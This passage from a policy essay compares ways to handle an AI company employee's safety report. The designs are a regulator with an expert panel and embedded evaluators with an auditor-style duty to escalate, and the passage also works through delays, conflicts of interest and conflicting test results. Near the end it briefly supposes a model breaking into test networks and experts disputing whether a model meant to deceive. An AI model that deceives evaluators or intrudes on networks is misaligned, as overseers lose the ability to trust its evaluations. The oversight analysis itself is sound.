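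### Design two: a regulator with a standing panel of experts

The EU AI Office already has most of the parts for this design. A report like Dana's could go through it as follows:

1. Dana reports directly to the regulator.
2. A technical member of staff reads the report and chooses two panel members with no ties to the company.
3. The panel members separately say which records and tests would settle the question, without learning Dana's name.
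4. The regulator demands the logs and access to the model.
5. Panel members or a hired evaluator repeat the test.
6. The regulator decides what the company must do and records its reasons, including any disagreement among the experts.

The European panel can also start the process by sending the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a large-scale risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An official who misunderstood a danger could therefore still hear about it from the experts.

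This design gives a regulator with legal power close access to experts. But the regulator still has to consult the panel, whose members have other jobs. The regulator's powers are also limited to what the law covers, so it might be unable to act on a serious danger that broke no rule.

### Design three: evaluators with a duty to escalate

An embedded evaluator who confirms Dana's concern today has no publicly announced duty to tell a regulator. American financial auditors have such a duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. The SEC (1997) adopted rules to carry it out.

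PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), from staff at the board that oversees auditors, explains the first steps for an auditor who finds signs of an illegal act. The auditor must determine whether one probably occurred, even if it seems too small to affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the company's audit committee knows.

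The auditor must then go to the full board if three conditions are met:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the company's financial statements.
- Senior managers haven't taken timely and appropriate action, and the board hasn't made them do so.
- The auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify changing its standard audit report or resigning.

Once the board has the auditor's report, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice, according to the law's text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*. If no copy arrives by then, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. The auditor can resign, but it still has to send the report. So if the board gets the report on Monday, the company has until Tuesday and the auditor has until Wednesday.

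The SEC keeps these notices confidential. It has received roughly 145 over 29 years, or about five a year, according to its *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025). The SEC says that the duty gives auditors more leverage to make managers correct illegal acts. The low number is consistent with this, since managers may give way before the auditor goes to the board. It is also consistent with auditors avoiding conclusions that would force them to report a client.

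A similar rule for AI could work like this:

1. The evaluator finds, from records or its own tests, that a published safety claim is seriously wrong or that a model is dangerous.
2. It tells a named senior employee responsible for safety, who has five business days to respond.
3. If the response is inadequate, the evaluator reports to the board.
4. The company has one business day to notify the regulator and send the evaluator a copy of the notice.
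5. If no copy arrives, the evaluator sends its own report to the regulator by the end of the next business day.

The rule for AI would need a wider trigger than section 10A, which covers only illegal acts. Charnock and colleagues suggest potential legal violations and imminent threats to safety as possible grounds for reporting to a government body, but they leave the exact criteria open. A vague trigger would let evaluators avoid hard decisions, and one that was too sensitive would send the regulator more reports than it could handle.

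Alongside Section 10A, auditing standards also require auditors to ask management and the audit committee about any complaints concerning the company's financial reporting, including those from its internal whistleblower programme, and what they did in response. AI evaluators could similarly ask for every staff complaint about safety tests. Dana's objection would then reach the evaluator without her having to approach anyone outside the company, as long as she had made it in writing and the company hadn't hidden it.

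Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators now take serious problems to a senior employee and then to the board, and also to government as the practice matures. They warn that companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them, so it may be hard to add reporting to government while the arrangements are voluntary. Apollo Research has the opposite worry, that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight.

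A law could require large developers to accept both the evaluators and their duty to escalate. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A duty to escalate would fit well into such an audit.

### Too many reports

Suppose a major incident prompts 480 people to send reports in one week. If each report takes a specialist half an hour to read, a single intake office with one specialist would need 30 working days to read them all, and Dana's report could spend most of her six weeks in the queue. Five specialists would need six days.

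A regulator would face the same problem, and its panel of part-time experts couldn't read hundreds of raw reports. The third design spreads the work among evaluators at different companies, and section 10A's high threshold has kept the number of notices small. But a six-person evaluator could still struggle if hundreds of reports were about one company. All three designs need extra readers who have already passed security checks and can step in during an emergency.

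### A real danger dismissed

In the first design, if the first expert to read Dana's report wrongly decides that an hour was long enough, the report might not reach anyone else. The office should therefore have a second specialist review every rejection, and Dana should remain free to go straight to the Attorney General.

The panel gives the regulator a better chance of catching the error, particularly if two members answer separately. In the third design, the evaluator may have worked beside the company's testers for months and come to share their assumptions. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who don't work inside the company should periodically review the findings. They also want individual evaluators to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. A junior evaluator who thought Dana was right could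 then be heard even if their boss disagreed.

### A release on Friday

If the company moves the release to Friday and Dana finds out on Monday, none of the designs works well without an emergency rule. The intake office would need a duty officer who could phone the regulator that day. The regulator would need experts on call and the power to order a short delay while someone repeated the test.

An embedded evaluator could have the test results by Tuesday, but giving management five business days to respond would take the process past Friday. When a danger is imminent, the evaluator should be able to tell the company's board and the regulator at the same time. California's 24-hour deadline for developers to report the most urgent incidents would be a reasonable model.

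Stopping a release on weak evidence could do harm. A delay of a few days to repeat one test is much easier to justify than an indefinite ban, and the regulator should have to show new evidence before extending the delay.

### A conflicted recipient

The evaluator best qualified to check Dana's claim may already work for her company. If evaluators had to disclose all their clients and financial ties to an intake office, the office could send the question to another evaluator. The office would also need a way to step aside, for example if its director had just left that company.

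Members of the European panel can't be employed by or under contract to an AI provider during their term, and they must declare their interests publicly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It is harder to detect whether a member hopes to work for a provider later.

Conflicts of interest are worst in the third design, because the evaluator depends on the company for access and sees its staff every day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They concede that rotation requires enough evaluators, and that so few people have the skills that excluding everyone with past ties to the industry would be impractical.

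Government inspectors would avoid some of these problems. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant. But a government would have to recruit AI inspectors from the same small group of experts and persuade them to accept government salaries.

### Recipients who disagree

Suppose an evaluator repeats Dana's test and the model breaks into 12 networks, above the threshold of 10. A national institute runs its own version and gets 8. The company stands by its original result of 3.

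Averaging these results would be a mistake, because breaking into a network shows that the model can do it, even if it failed in another test where it may only have needed more time or better tools. Someone should check whether the 12 successes were real, because the model might have found the answers online or received help from a tester. If they were real and both groups used the same 20 networks, the model is above the threshold, whatever the institute found.

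Many disagreements are harder to settle. Two experts can read the same transcript and disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone, and neither can point to a decisive success. The law then has to specify who decides, and in the second design the regulator does. An intake office could only pass on both opinions, and evaluators could only give theirs to the board and, if necessary, the regulator.

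Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements with the developer alongside their findings. The same approach would suit disagreements between experts, though the published account should leave out any detail that identifies the engineer. The regulator might still have to act before the experts agree, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards until someone has run a better test.
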